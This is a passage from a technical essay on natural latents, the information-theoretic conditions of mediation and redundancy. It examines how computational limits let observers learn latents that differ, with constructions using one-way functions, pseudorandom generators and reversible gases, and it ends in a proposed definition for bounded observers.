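The mediation error ε_med is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which the observables are independent given Λ. With two observables, it equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the number of bits that one observable still provides about the other once Λ is known.

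A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In the approximate version, H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both at most ε_red. A natural latent satisfies mediation and redundancy.

For example, let s, a and b be independent fair bits, and let X₁ = (s, a) and X₂ = (s, b). The table gives the errors in bits.

| Latent Λ | Mediation error | H(Λ\|X₁) | H(Λ\|X₂) |
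|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s and a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s, a and b | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are approximately independent.

### A mediator determines every redundant latent

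Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant. Λ accounts for everything the two observables have in common, including Λ′, so it should determine Λ′. The proof bounds the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ.

1. Split that uncertainty into the part that X₁ would resolve and the part that it would leave: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁,Λ).
2. The second part is at most H(Λ′|X₁), and so at most ε_red.
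3. The first part can only grow if X₂ joins Λ′, so it is at most I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂,Λ). The first of these terms is the mediation error, and the second is at most H(Λ′|X₂), which is at most ε_red.

Adding these up gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

If both errors are zero, Λ′ is a function of Λ. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a forum post about the theorem, also proves this with entropies. Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams instead. They attach one copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂, each of which adds an error of ε_red. The observables are independent given Λ, so the two copies are too. A variable can be independent of itself only if it has a single value, so each value of Λ fixes the value of Λ′.

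### Smallest mediator, largest redundant latent

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it, which makes it minimal among mediators. In the example, s and a together determine s. A natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant latent and is maximal among those. Two natural latents for the same observables therefore determine each other and differ only in their labels, as s and 1 − s do. In the approximate case, each leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the other.

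A natural latent therefore gives Alice her guarantee, because Bob's latent is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell show that no other mediator does. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. The guarantee must cover this choice, so Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant. The argument assumes that Alice's latent is a mediator. Without this assumption, a constant would also satisfy the guarantee, since it is a function of anything.

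Two observables have an exact natural latent only if they are independent given some quantity that can be determined from either one alone. Many pairs have no such quantity. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a report of it that is wrong one time in ten. All four combinations can occur, so only a constant is exactly redundant, and a constant leaves the 0.53 bits of mutual information between X₁ and X₂ unexplained. X₁ itself mediates, but it is not redundant, because X₂ leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

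Whether a natural latent exists also depends on how the agents divide the world into observables. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's earlier work, describes two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. Each position alone reveals the shared sign. But if the observables are the particles' center of mass and the distance between them, the distance reveals nothing about the sign, and the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physics favors variables that describe separate places, but that would rule out the center of mass, which physicists use all the time.

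### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with Carol, who flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. She considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias is the mediator Λ, and its mediation error is zero because the flips are independent given the bias. Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often.

The first batch determines Λ′ exactly. The second leaves some uncertainty about Λ′, because the two batches may have different majorities if the coin is nearly fair. Summing over all 1,001² combinations of head counts gives H(Λ′|X₂) = 0.058 bits. As a rough check, 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of possible biases are that close to one half. For those coins, the second batch leaves about one bit of uncertainty about Λ′, which gives 0.06 bits on average over all coins.

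With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, by about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to tighten this bound to 0.058 bits. The proof above gives the tighter bound because the two redundancy errors enter separately and one of them is zero. By the normal approximation, the actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

However, the median is not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only 0.94 of them, so its mediation error is about 3 bits. The exact bias mediates between the batches, but it is a real number that no finite number of flips determines, so H(Λ|X₁) is infinite. Rounding the bias makes it easier to determine but increases the mediation error.

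### Stochastic latents and a proof that failed

An older definition, the stochastic natural latent, works better for the bias. The latent must still mediate, but redundancy requires only that I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁) be small, so that either observable adds little information about the latent once the other is known. For the exact bias and large batches, each of these is about half a bit regardless of batch size, because a second batch of the same size halves the variance of the estimate.

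The older definition gives a weaker guarantee. In the three-bit example, s together with a coin toss that nobody observes is also a stochastic natural latent, and Bob's latent can't determine that toss. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one, as defined above, exists with comparable errors. The proof is easy when the errors are zero. In August 2025 they announced a proof of the approximate case in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report finding a fatal flaw in that proof after about 20 hours of work. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it.

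In *Redux*, published a year after the first announcement, Lorell (2026) gives a new proof that he produced with language models and checked with the proof assistant Lean. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some function of them has deterministic errors that sum to at most 1,771 times the summed stochastic errors of any latent. In comments on the post, readers report lowering the constant to 698 and then to 96, and extending the result to more than two observables. One reader wrote a separate formal statement of the conjecture and confirmed that the proof covers it. Numerical tests suggest that the true constant is close to 2, and a reader reports that it is at least 1.948.

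The current constant is too large to help with Carol's coin. The stochastic errors of the bias add up to 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. But a constant latent already has a total error of 3.9 bits. The theorem is informative only when the stochastic errors add up to about 1% or less of the information the observables share. Alice's guarantee doesn't depend on this result because it already uses the deterministic definition.

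### Where the theorems assume unlimited computing

None of this matters for Carol, who only has to count heads. In general, though, there are several points where the theorems don't account for how much computation is needed.

When Bob's latent "determines" Alice's, each value of his goes with only one value of hers. Some function therefore translates his values into hers, but evaluating it may take longer than the age of the universe. In the exact case, Bob can translate by sampling an X₁ consistent with the value of his latent and then applying f₁. This is fast if his model can quickly generate observables from its latent and f₁ is fast to compute, but the theorem doesn't require either condition.

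The approximate version has the same gap. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post, defines "determined by" as a conditional entropy near zero and leaves open whether this implies that some function usually gives the right value. For an observer with unlimited computing power, it does. With 0.058 bits of uncertainty, the best guess is right at least 97% of the time, but finding that guess may require a long search.

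The definition of redundancy doesn't limit how much computation f₁ and f₂ can take. A cipher key is therefore redundant across two long ciphertexts if each of them determines it, even though no known fast program can recover the key from either.

The mediation error is also a Shannon quantity, so it includes every dependence between the observables that remains given the latent. A latent can therefore fail to mediate because of a dependence that no fast test would detect.

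Agreement on Observables requires Alice and Bob to have exactly the same predictive distribution. The theorems allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but not in this agreement. Real learners estimate the distribution from data and may arrive at different distributions, as learners using Gaussian elimination and gradient descent would on a 1,000-bit parity.

Finding a latent also takes computation. Lorell's theorem shows that a deterministic natural latent exists but doesn't construct one, and he lists a constructive proof among the next steps. For finite observables, one could search by trying every function of them, but even two 10-bit observables have at least 2^1,000,000 such functions.

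Wentworth and Lorell consider one limited kind of observer, a system that must predict some observables from others through a narrow channel. They expect such a system to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest mediator. The channel limits how many bits pass through the system, but not how many steps the system can take to compute them.

### The missing account of encoding

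Chan and colleagues raised the underlying problem in 2023, pointing out that all the results were about information rather than how a mind represents it. Their example is a one-way permutation f. X and f(X) have the largest possible mutual information, but in practice f(X) does not help in working out X.

This matters because the theory is meant to support the hypothesis that many different minds learn similar concepts. Chan and colleagues take this to mean that the concepts are recognizably the same and fairly easy to translate, which information theory alone can't express. They thought that most of the results might carry over to a version of information theory with computational limits, but found it very plausible that this would take a lot more work and important changes to the theory.

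Wentworth replied that he totally agreed and had been working mainly on this problem for the past month. The 2025 theorems still use Shannon's entropy. Suppose Alice's latent is a long random string s that both observables contain, and Bob's is f(s). Both latents are natural, so the theorem implies they are the same up to relabeling. Alice can convert her latent into Bob's in a fraction of a second, but nobody with a realistic computing budget could recover hers from his alone.

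## Natural latents that bounded observers cannot see, and ones that only they have

Bob, who has only f(s), can still recover s from the observables, because both contain s. If they contained only f(s), no fast observer could recover s from the data. The first of three examples develops this idea. All three are constructions that apply Wentworth and Lorell's definitions directly, and none comes from a published paper.

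### One latent in two forms

Let s be a random n-bit string and p a one-way permutation. Let X₁ consist of p(s) and private noise a, and let X₂ consist of p(s) and independent noise b.

The latent p(s) is redundant because anyone can copy it from either observable. It mediates because, given p(s), only a and b remain unknown, and they are independent. The latent s is also redundant because either observable determines it, since each value of p(s) comes from only one s. It mediates because it determines p(s), which again leaves only a and b unknown. Both are exact natural latents, and each is a function of the other.

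For a small example, let s be a number from 1 to 10 and let p(s) be the remainder of 2ˢ after division by 11. As s goes from 1 to 10, p(s) is 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. Each number appears once, so an observer who sees a 3 can look up that s is 8. With a suitable 2,048-bit prime and base in place of 11 and 2, computing p(s) takes at most about 4,000 multiplications, but no known program for an ordinary computer can find s from p(s) in a reasonable time.

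Alice's model draws s at random and computes p(s), while Bob's draws p(s) directly as a random string. Their predictions agree exactly, so the theorem's guarantee holds. But a fast Bob can't compute Alice's latent, s, and a fast Alice can't infer it from the data. She can know s only if she generated the data or someone told her. If a third observable contains s, an ideal reasoner who has seen X₁ predicts it perfectly, but a fast one has almost no chance.

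### Two halves of a generator's output

Now let a pseudorandom generator stretch a random 128-bit seed to 768 bits. X₁ is the first 384 bits and X₂ is the last 384.

The seed is redundant if no two seeds give the same first half or the same second half. There are about 2²⁵⁵ pairs of seeds, and under a random function each pair agrees on a given 384-bit half with probability 2⁻³⁸⁴, so the condition fails with probability about 2⁻¹²⁹ for each half. The seed also mediates between the halves because it fixes both. If the generator meets the redundancy condition, the seed is therefore an exact natural latent, and the halves share 128 bits of mutual information.

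No fast test can distinguish the 768 bits from coin tosses, so the two halves look like independent noise to a fast observer. A constant therefore appears to mediate between them. Since a constant is always redundant, the fast observer's natural latent is trivial.

No other latent that a fast observer could compute from either half alone does better. Suppose fast programs f₁ and f₂ compute such a latent from the first and second half, so their answers always agree. Comparing the answers is a fast test, so f₁ and f₂ must also agree almost always when run on two independent random strings. This can happen only if both programs almost always give the same fixed answer.

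The fast observer can still have a model that includes the seed, such as the program that draws a seed and runs the generator. In that model, the seed mediates between the two halves of the output. But the observer can't work out the seed from the first half, so it predicts the second half no better than chance. If it is given the right seed, it can confirm it by running the generator once.

The ideal reasoner gives each possible output a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, while a fast observer who treats the data as noise gives it 2⁻⁷⁶⁸. Their predictions diverge by 640 bits, so they violate Wentworth and Lorell's condition that both agents agree on the observables. Yet no fast test on samples would reveal the disagreement.

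### Finding a latent in a complete table

The nearest published result concerns a different kind of hardness. Information theorists have studied mediators and redundant latents under other names since the 1970s. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) gives the two standard definitions. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest redundant latent, and Wyner's common information is the smallest number of bits that any mediator carries about the two observables. If an exact natural latent exists, both equal its entropy, which is 128 bits for the two halves. For a coin toss and a report that is wrong one time in ten, the Gács–Körner value is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and Wyner's value is 0.87 bits.

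Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*, show that finding the smallest mediator is hard even for an observer with the complete table of probabilities. Once a mediator's value is fixed, the observables are independent, so the pairs of values that can still occur form a rectangle in the table. They construct tables in which a mediator can carry fewer bits than X₁ only if the table has a large enough rectangle without zeros. Deciding whether such a rectangle exists is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate Wyner's common information to within 1/(8N²) bits, where N is the number of nonzero entries.

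Exact natural latents are much easier to find from a full table of joint probabilities. A program can link each value of X₁ to every value of X₂ that can occur with it and follow the links to find the connected groups of values, which form the largest redundant latent. It then only has to check that the observables are independent within each group. For the two halves, however, the table has 2¹²⁸ nonzero entries. The seed is hard to find because the observer can't write out the table and has only samples and the generator's code.

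### A gas that forgets nothing

The third example is the exact state of a gas at two times. A box has 1,000 cells, each empty or occupied by one particle, with all arrangements equally likely. A reversible rule moves the particles without creating or destroying any. X₁ is the initial arrangement, and X₂ is the arrangement after T steps.

Running the rule forward gives X₂ from X₁, and running it backward gives X₁ from X₂. The whole arrangement is therefore redundant, and it mediates because it fixes both observables. An ideal reasoner's natural latent is the whole 1,000-bit arrangement. The number of particles never changes, so it is redundant too, and if all particles have the same energy, it also gives the total energy. But the number has only about 6 bits of entropy, so X₁ and X₂ still share about 994 bits once it is known, and it does not mediate.

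In the table, the fast observer of the gas has too little time to simulate T steps, and we assume it cannot distinguish the rest of the arrangement from noise.

| Observables share | Latent | Redundant for ideal reasoner | Redundant for fast observer | Mediates for ideal reasoner | Mediates for fast observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(s) | p(s) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| p(s) | s | yes | no | yes | yes |
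| Seed | Seed | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Seed | A constant | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Gas | Whole arrangement | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gas | Number of particles | yes | yes | no | yes |

The gas differs from the other examples because its rule is fast to compute in both directions. An observer with time for T steps can simulate the gas and compare the result with X₂. But a liter of air has roughly 10³² collisions per second, so a computer that handled 10¹⁸ collisions per second would need about three million years to simulate one second of the air's motion. Energy becomes the natural latent only for an observer who can't run the simulation and has no shortcut. Nobody has proved that real gases have no shortcut.

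Wentworth and Lorell give a related example, a random process in which one part of the state almost never changes over T steps and another is approximately ergodic. They expect the unchanging part to be a natural latent between the first state and the last. This holds if the process includes real randomness, which erases the rest of the starting state. Under a deterministic, reversible rule, the exact starting state can always be recovered from the last.

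Ergodicity doesn't guarantee that a system loses information about its past. In an ergodic system, nearly every trajectory spends time in each region in proportion to the region's size. *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity* (2013) argues that gases approach equilibrium because they are ergodic outside a small set of states. This helps explain why a gas spreads through its container. But a point that moves around a circle in steps of an irrational fraction of a turn is also ergodic, and its position at any time determines all its earlier positions. Two points that start close together stay close, so even an imprecise measurement predicts later positions as precisely as it gives the current one.

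### The reply that observations are coarse

A defender of natural latents can answer that nobody observes the exact state of a gas. Instruments are imprecise and measure only part of it, and chaos magnifies whatever they miss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many authors consider it an important mark of chaos that nearby trajectories diverge exponentially fast. Hammett, in *Chaos intro billiard balls GWH*, cites a textbook exercise in which the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the universe is enough to make the paths of air molecules at room temperature completely different after about 60 collisions, or around ten billionths of a second.

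The forum post *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* compares this to a random function that takes many input bits and returns one. If 20 of the inputs are unknown, about a million combinations remain, and almost exactly half of them give a 1, so the best guess is right only about 50.04% of the time. The post argues that a chaotic gas behaves similarly, so a few unknown details wipe out all information about its later state except for conserved quantities such as energy.

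This reply does not depend on a computing budget. If the missing details erase everything else, then energy is an approximate natural latent between two blurred measurements even for an ideal reasoner. *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* describes a forecaster who knows everything about the gas exactly except for one atom's position, which is known only to within one angstrom, about the width of an atom. It suggests that even this forecaster could not say with 51% confidence which half of the box will have more molecules.

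The reply makes the natural latent depend on the observer's instruments, and it applies only to quantities that nobody can measure exactly. The first two examples involve a few hundred or a few thousand bits, which anyone can copy without error. Computer files and DNA sequences are data of this kind. Measuring such data more coarsely would only discard information.

### Barriers between the sciences

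Epistemic reductionism holds that scientists could in principle explain biology, psychology and other higher-level sciences in terms of physics. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, argue that this could fail even if everything is physical, because a lower level might determine a higher one in a way that no scientist could discover.

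Herzog and colleagues' real-world example is Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. Its severity closely follows the number of repeats of a three-letter sequence on chromosome 4, but they hold that nobody can use the state of the brain to diagnose it or predict death. That overstates the case, since brain scans of people with the gene show tissue loss years before symptoms appear.

In their thought experiment, an animal with 60 neurons moves its right limb when it sees red and its left limb when it sees green. Each neuron is active or silent, and almost every trial produces a new pattern of activity. Researchers can predict the movement from the color but find nothing in common among the patterns for red. There are 2⁶⁰ possible patterns, so recording them all at one per second would take longer than the age of the universe.

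A large number of patterns is not enough to hide the color from a bounded observer. If the color were the exclusive-or of an unknown set of neurons, Gaussian elimination would usually find the set from a little over 60 recordings. The paper's two-neuron version doesn't hide the color either. It codes red as (1,1) or (1,0) and green as (0,1) or (0,0), so the first neuron alone reveals the color, although Herzog and colleagues claim that neither neuron does.

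Their appendix proposes a different rule, which is true if every condition holds on at least one of three lists. A condition might be that neuron 3 is silent. The theorem they cite shows that such rules are hard to learn if the learner must state the answer in the same form. But the rule can be rewritten as a set of clauses, each requiring at least one of up to three conditions to hold. For 60 neurons there are about 288,000 possible clauses. A learner can start with all of them and cross out any that fail in a recording where the rule is true. By a standard bound, about 20 million recordings are enough to bring the error below 1%.

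Herzog and colleagues also cite a result by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, which does support their conclusion. If problems such as factoring are hard, no fast learner can learn general logical formulas, whatever form its hypotheses take. In a working version of the animal, 59 neurons could fire at random and the last could show the color, encrypted with a pseudorandom function of the other 59 and a key in the animal's wiring. For an ideal reasoner, the color would be a natural latent between the neural activity and the movement. A fast observer with only recordings of the neurons could not read the color from them.

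Researchers could also examine the wiring. Herzog and colleagues reply that even eight neurons can be connected in 2⁶⁴ ways. But a researcher who can test one connection at a time needs only 64 tests, so the key stays hidden only from someone who can't inspect where the animal stores it.

Herzog and colleagues consider temperature an easy case because it depends on the average energy per atom. If it had depended on the atoms' positions and speeds in a complicated enough way, physicists might never have found the connection. Herzog and colleagues also distinguish barriers from noise, since strong noise in the animal's brain would disrupt its response to colors, while encryption hides the signal from researchers without affecting the response.

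### An encrypted mind

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a simple case, the computer encrypts each bit by taking its exclusive-or with a key bit, so the bits 1 and 0 with the key bits 1 and 1 become 0 and 1. The exclusive-or of the encrypted bits is 1, and the exclusive-or of the key bits is 0. Combining these two results by exclusive-or gives 1, which is the exclusive-or of the original bits. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any computation on encrypted data.

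In his talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether an encrypted simulation of a person would be conscious if the key were lost. Jessica Taylor turns this question into an argument in the forum post *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*.

1. Suppose that a digital computer can be conscious, and that it remains so when its computation is encrypted and the key is nearby.
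2. Moving the key one centimeter further away should make no difference. Repeating this takes the key a light-year away.
3. Destroying the distant key should make no difference either, because nothing that happens there can immediately affect the computer.
4. The encrypted mind then has beliefs that nobody could efficiently work out from the exact physical state of the computer.

Taylor sees three ways to interpret this result. Facts about minds might go beyond what anyone can efficiently derive from all of reality. Reality might have more computing power than physics does, or it might contain more information. She finds the first option least intuitive and tentatively accepts that one of the other two is true, which would make strict physicalism false.

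One of the first replies to the post defends the first option. The commenter sees no reason why someone who knows the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. The first construction supports this, because p(s) determines s completely even though no fast program can find s. Taylor's conclusion requires the stronger assumption that whatever fixes the facts about a mind must also make them quick to compute. Herzog and colleagues start from similar cryptography but draw a conclusion only about what scientists can explain, and they note that physicalism does not settle whether such barriers exist.

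Others reject the first step. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified form of homomorphic encryption to argue that no algorithm can generate the experiences of a particular, typical human being.

### How often nature hides information

Krakauer (2015), in *Cryptographic Nature*, argues that encryption is widespread in living things because organisms gain an advantage by keeping useful information from competitors and parasites. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness covers itself with one protein at a time, encoded by one of 1,000 to 2,000 genes. A cell has about a 1% chance of switching to a new gene in each generation, so the immune system keeps encountering unfamiliar proteins.

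This is a weak form of hiding. Choosing one of 2,000 genes takes only 11 bits. The next coat is unpredictable because the choice is random, so unlimited computing power would not help the immune system.

Ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, come closer to encryption. They keep a scrambled copy of their genome for reproduction, and cut and rearrange it to build a working copy. No one knows why the genome is scrambled. David Prescott, who discovered the mechanism, suggested that it helps ciliates adapt. Krakauer prefers the explanation that it stops viruses from using the genes, since a virus would have to carry the whole unscrambling procedure in its own small genome. If he is right, the virus is a bounded observer whose limit is the length of its program. Biologists don't have this limit and can compare the two copies.

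Krakauer acknowledges that natural encryption is approximate and was not designed to conceal the nature of reality. He also explains how a coarser description can remove the need for a key. In his example, random mutations change the rule of a cellular automaton from 240 to 241, then to 243, then to 242. Predicting individual cells requires knowing when each change happened, but all four rules produce the same general kind of pattern, with separate simple structures that are stable or repeat.

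Chaos has a similar effect on weather. Hammett points out that butterflies can't make it snow in New York in July, but they can change the dates on which it rains. Chaos therefore hides the details but leaves large-scale regularities such as the seasons intact. Wolfram Science describes the same pattern in a cellular automaton that imitates a gas, where the total energy stays constant while its distribution among the particles becomes increasingly random.

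As further evidence that barriers are common, Herzog and colleagues cite studies showing that the usual methods of biologists and neuroscientists fail to explain a radio or a simple microprocessor. But engineers understand both devices, so these failures are better evidence of limits in the methods than of a barrier in nature.

The planted clique problem suggests that structure can be hidden from bounded observers without anyone designing it to be. Most functions of many bits have no pattern that a fast learner could find. But natural processes are not a random sample of all functions, and many are local and tolerate noise.

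No known case outside cryptography has the full structure of the shared seed, in which two natural observables determine a common cause that no fast observer can find. Such a case would be hard to find. Herzog and colleagues note that scientists can prove that no barrier exists by explaining the system, but can never prove that one does. The concepts people already share are also a biased sample, because bounded observers had to find them.

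## Natural latents redefined for bounded observers

Wentworth and Lorell's conditions put no limit on the time it takes to compute a latent from an observable, or on the tests used to detect any remaining dependence between the observables. A version for bounded observers has to limit both. The definition below does this with the tools cryptographers use for pseudorandomness. The definition and the derivation after it do not come from a published paper.

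### Fast readers and fast tests

A latent Λ is redundant for a bounded observer if there are fast programs f₁ and f₂, called readers, such that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) each equal Λ except with a small probability r.

A latent M mediates for a bounded observer if X₁ and X₂ look independent to that observer given M. More exactly, if X₁ is replaced with a fresh draw from P[X₁|M], made without using X₂, then no fast test that reads M, X₁ and X₂ can detect the replacement with an advantage above δ. The original mediation error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of the real and altered triples. The new condition compares the same two distributions but counts only the differences that fast tests can detect.

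A bounded natural latent satisfies both conditions. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ start with the same random 100-bit header. X₁ continues with the first half of a pseudorandom generator's output, and X₂ with the second half. For an ideal reasoner, the header doesn't mediate between X₁ and X₂, because both halves come from the same 128-bit seed. For a fast observer, the header does mediate and is easy to read, so the header alone is a bounded natural latent.

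### Recovering Alice's latent by resampling

Wentworth and Lorell prove that a mediator determines every redundant latent by splitting an entropy with the chain rule. The chain rule fails for fast observers if one-way functions exist, so a bounded version needs a different argument. It also needs the additional assumption that Bob can quickly generate an observable from his mediator.

Suppose Alice's latent Λ has fast readers, and Bob holds the value of a mediator M. Bob draws a sample X₁′ of the first observable given M and runs Alice's reader f₁ on it.

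1. On real data, each reader is wrong with probability at most r, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) differ with probability at most 2r.
2. "Run both readers and compare the answers" is a fast test. If it disagreed much more often on (M, X₁′, X₂) than on the real data, it would detect the replacement. So f₁(X₁′) and f₂(X₂) differ with probability at most 2r + δ.
3. Since f₂(X₂) equals Λ except with probability r, f₁(X₁′) equals Λ except with probability at most 3r + δ.

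If each reader is wrong 1% of the time and δ is one in a million, Bob gets Alice's latent right about 97% of the time. The argument uses X₂, but Bob doesn't need to see either observable.

Bob's sampler doesn't have to be exact either. In the header example, suppose Bob stores the header backwards. He reverses it, appends 384 coin tosses and applies Alice's reader, which copies the first 100 bits. Real data contain a generator's output where Bob's sample has coin tosses, but no fast test can distinguish the two.

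The resampling step has a precedent in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, which constructs near-optimal approximate latents by redrawing variables but sets no limit on computation. Bob's translation is random. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* also allows this, since one latent there may be a function of the other plus independent noise.

### Removing one condition at a time

Each row of the table violates one of the three requirements. As before, s is a random string, p is a one-way permutation, and both observables also contain private noise.

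| Both observables contain | Alice's latent | Bob's latent | Missing requirement | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(s) | s | p(s) | Fast readers | Bob can sample X₁, but no fast program reads s from it |
| s | s | p(s) | Fast sampling | To sample X₁, Bob would have to invert p |
| s | s | A constant | Mediation | Bob's sample contains a new, unrelated s |

In the second row, both s and p(s) are bounded natural latents, since a fast program can copy s from either observable or compute p(s) from it, and each mediates. Two natural latents are always equivalent for ideal reasoners, but fast reasoners may be able to translate between them in only one direction, here from s to p(s).

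The derivation also relies on combining programs. The test runs two readers and compares their answers, and Bob runs a reader on a sampler's output. Polynomial-time programs can be combined this way, but narrower sets of predictors may not allow it.

For example, suppose the observer is a linear probe, and let X₁ and X₂ be two copies of a fair bit. The probe can read the bit from either copy, and Bob's latent is a constant. If we replace X₁ with a fresh coin toss, the two bits agree only half the time. But each bit has the same average as before, so a logistic regression trained to tell real pairs from altered ones can't get its loss below 1 bit, for the same reason that it fails on exclusive-or. The constant therefore mediates for this observer. Bob can easily sample X₁ by tossing a coin, but he recovers the shared bit only half the time.

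Giving the tests slightly more computing power than the readers fixes the problem. The derivation uses only one test, which checks whether the two readers agree, so it is enough for the allowed set to include that test.

### Observers with different budgets

Suppose Alice has a small budget and Bob a much larger one, and her latent has readers that fit her budget. Bob can run these readers too, so his larger set of tests includes comparing them. If his mediator passes every test in that set, he can recover Alice's latent as long as he can sample an observable.

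The guarantee that a simpler observer's concepts carry over to a more powerful one does not hold in reverse. In the gas example, a powerful observer may use the whole arrangement of particles as its latent, and a simpler observer that has only the number of particles can't recover that arrangement.

Even the upward direction requires the more powerful observer to have a mediator for the same pair of observables, which it may lack if it divides the world differently. Two observers with equal budgets can also differ if they search in different ways, as Gaussian elimination and gradient descent do on parities.

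The derivation relaxes the requirement that both agents have exactly the same predictive distribution. It uses Alice's readers but not her distribution, and it requires Bob's samples to pass fast tests against real data. How much disagreement a theory of natural latents can tolerate depends heavily on how one measures the disagreement.

### Tiny mixtures

The forum post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that the original theory is not robust to disagreement measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. In its example, X₁ is a random million-bit input to a channel and X₂ is the output. Alice is almost sure that the channel copies its input, but assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to it being broken and outputting unrelated random bits. Bob is almost sure that the channel is broken, and assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working.

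Alice's and Bob's distributions diverge by only about 50 bits in each direction, because 50 bits of evidence would turn one opinion into the other. Alice's natural latent is the million-bit input. It mediates exactly, and its redundancy error is about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. Bob's natural latent is a constant, with a mediation error of about the same size. The two latents therefore differ by a million bits. With longer channels and smaller probabilities, both latents become arbitrarily exact, while the difference between them grows exponentially with the divergence.

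One of several repairs the post considers is to choose latents by resampling. The two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what each value of a latent implies about the observables. The post later adds a general bound of this kind, which weakens as the number of observables grows. Another repair is to define natural latents relative to the environment's true distribution instead of each agent's beliefs.

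The post *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves that if a latent remains natural when the weights of a mixture change, it is approximately natural for every distribution in the mixture. Neither latent in the channel example meets that condition. If each possibility had a weight of one half, the constant would leave about half a million bits unexplained, and the output would leave about half a million bits of the input uncertain.

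Commenters on the tiny-mixtures post questioned whether the result is a flaw. One compared it to a short paper that settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. Such a paper contains few bits but should change how a researcher divides up the subject. Fifty bits is also a lot of evidence, enough to change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

Fast tests distinguish Alice from Bob where the divergence does not. Comparing a million-bit input with the output takes about a million steps and almost always reveals whether the channel works. If it works, Bob's samples fail the test on the first check. If it is broken, Alice's readers disagree, so her latent isn't redundant. Either way, only one latent satisfies the bounded definition on the real data. This version of agreement excludes the counterexample, but only once the agents have seen a transmission. Agents with different budgets can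 keep disagreeing however much data they see.

### Noise that no budget removes

Some translations would fail even with unlimited computing. Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature with independent errors of about 0.1 degrees. If each reader rounds to a whole degree, the readers disagree about 11% of the time, when a rounding boundary lies between the two measurements. Rounding to the nearest ten degrees cuts this to about 1%, but then the latent no longer explains why the measurements agree to a fraction of a degree, and a fast test will detect this.

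Two 2026 forum posts calculate this trade-off for variables with a joint normal distribution. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* explains why exact natural latents are fragile. If X₂ copies a fair bit X₁ 99% of the time and is an independent coin toss otherwise, the mutual information falls only from 1 to 0.955 bits, but the largest exactly redundant latent falls from 1 bit to zero.

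*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* uses the stochastic definition, in which a redundancy error is the information one observable adds about the latent once the other is known. It shows that, for any latent and any two observables, the two redundancy errors sum to the latent's information about the observables, plus the mediation error, minus the mutual information between the observables. When mediation is exact, the sum of the redundancy errors is therefore the information the latent carries beyond what the observables share.

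For normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, at least one error must be 0.18 bits or more. This lower bound rises to about 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1, and disappears only when the two variables are identical. Requiring exact mediation makes the redundancy error larger, up to half a bit for each observable. An observer with unlimited computing power faces the same limits, so a bounded definition has to allow reader errors that don't shrink to zero.

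### Natural latents for individual strings

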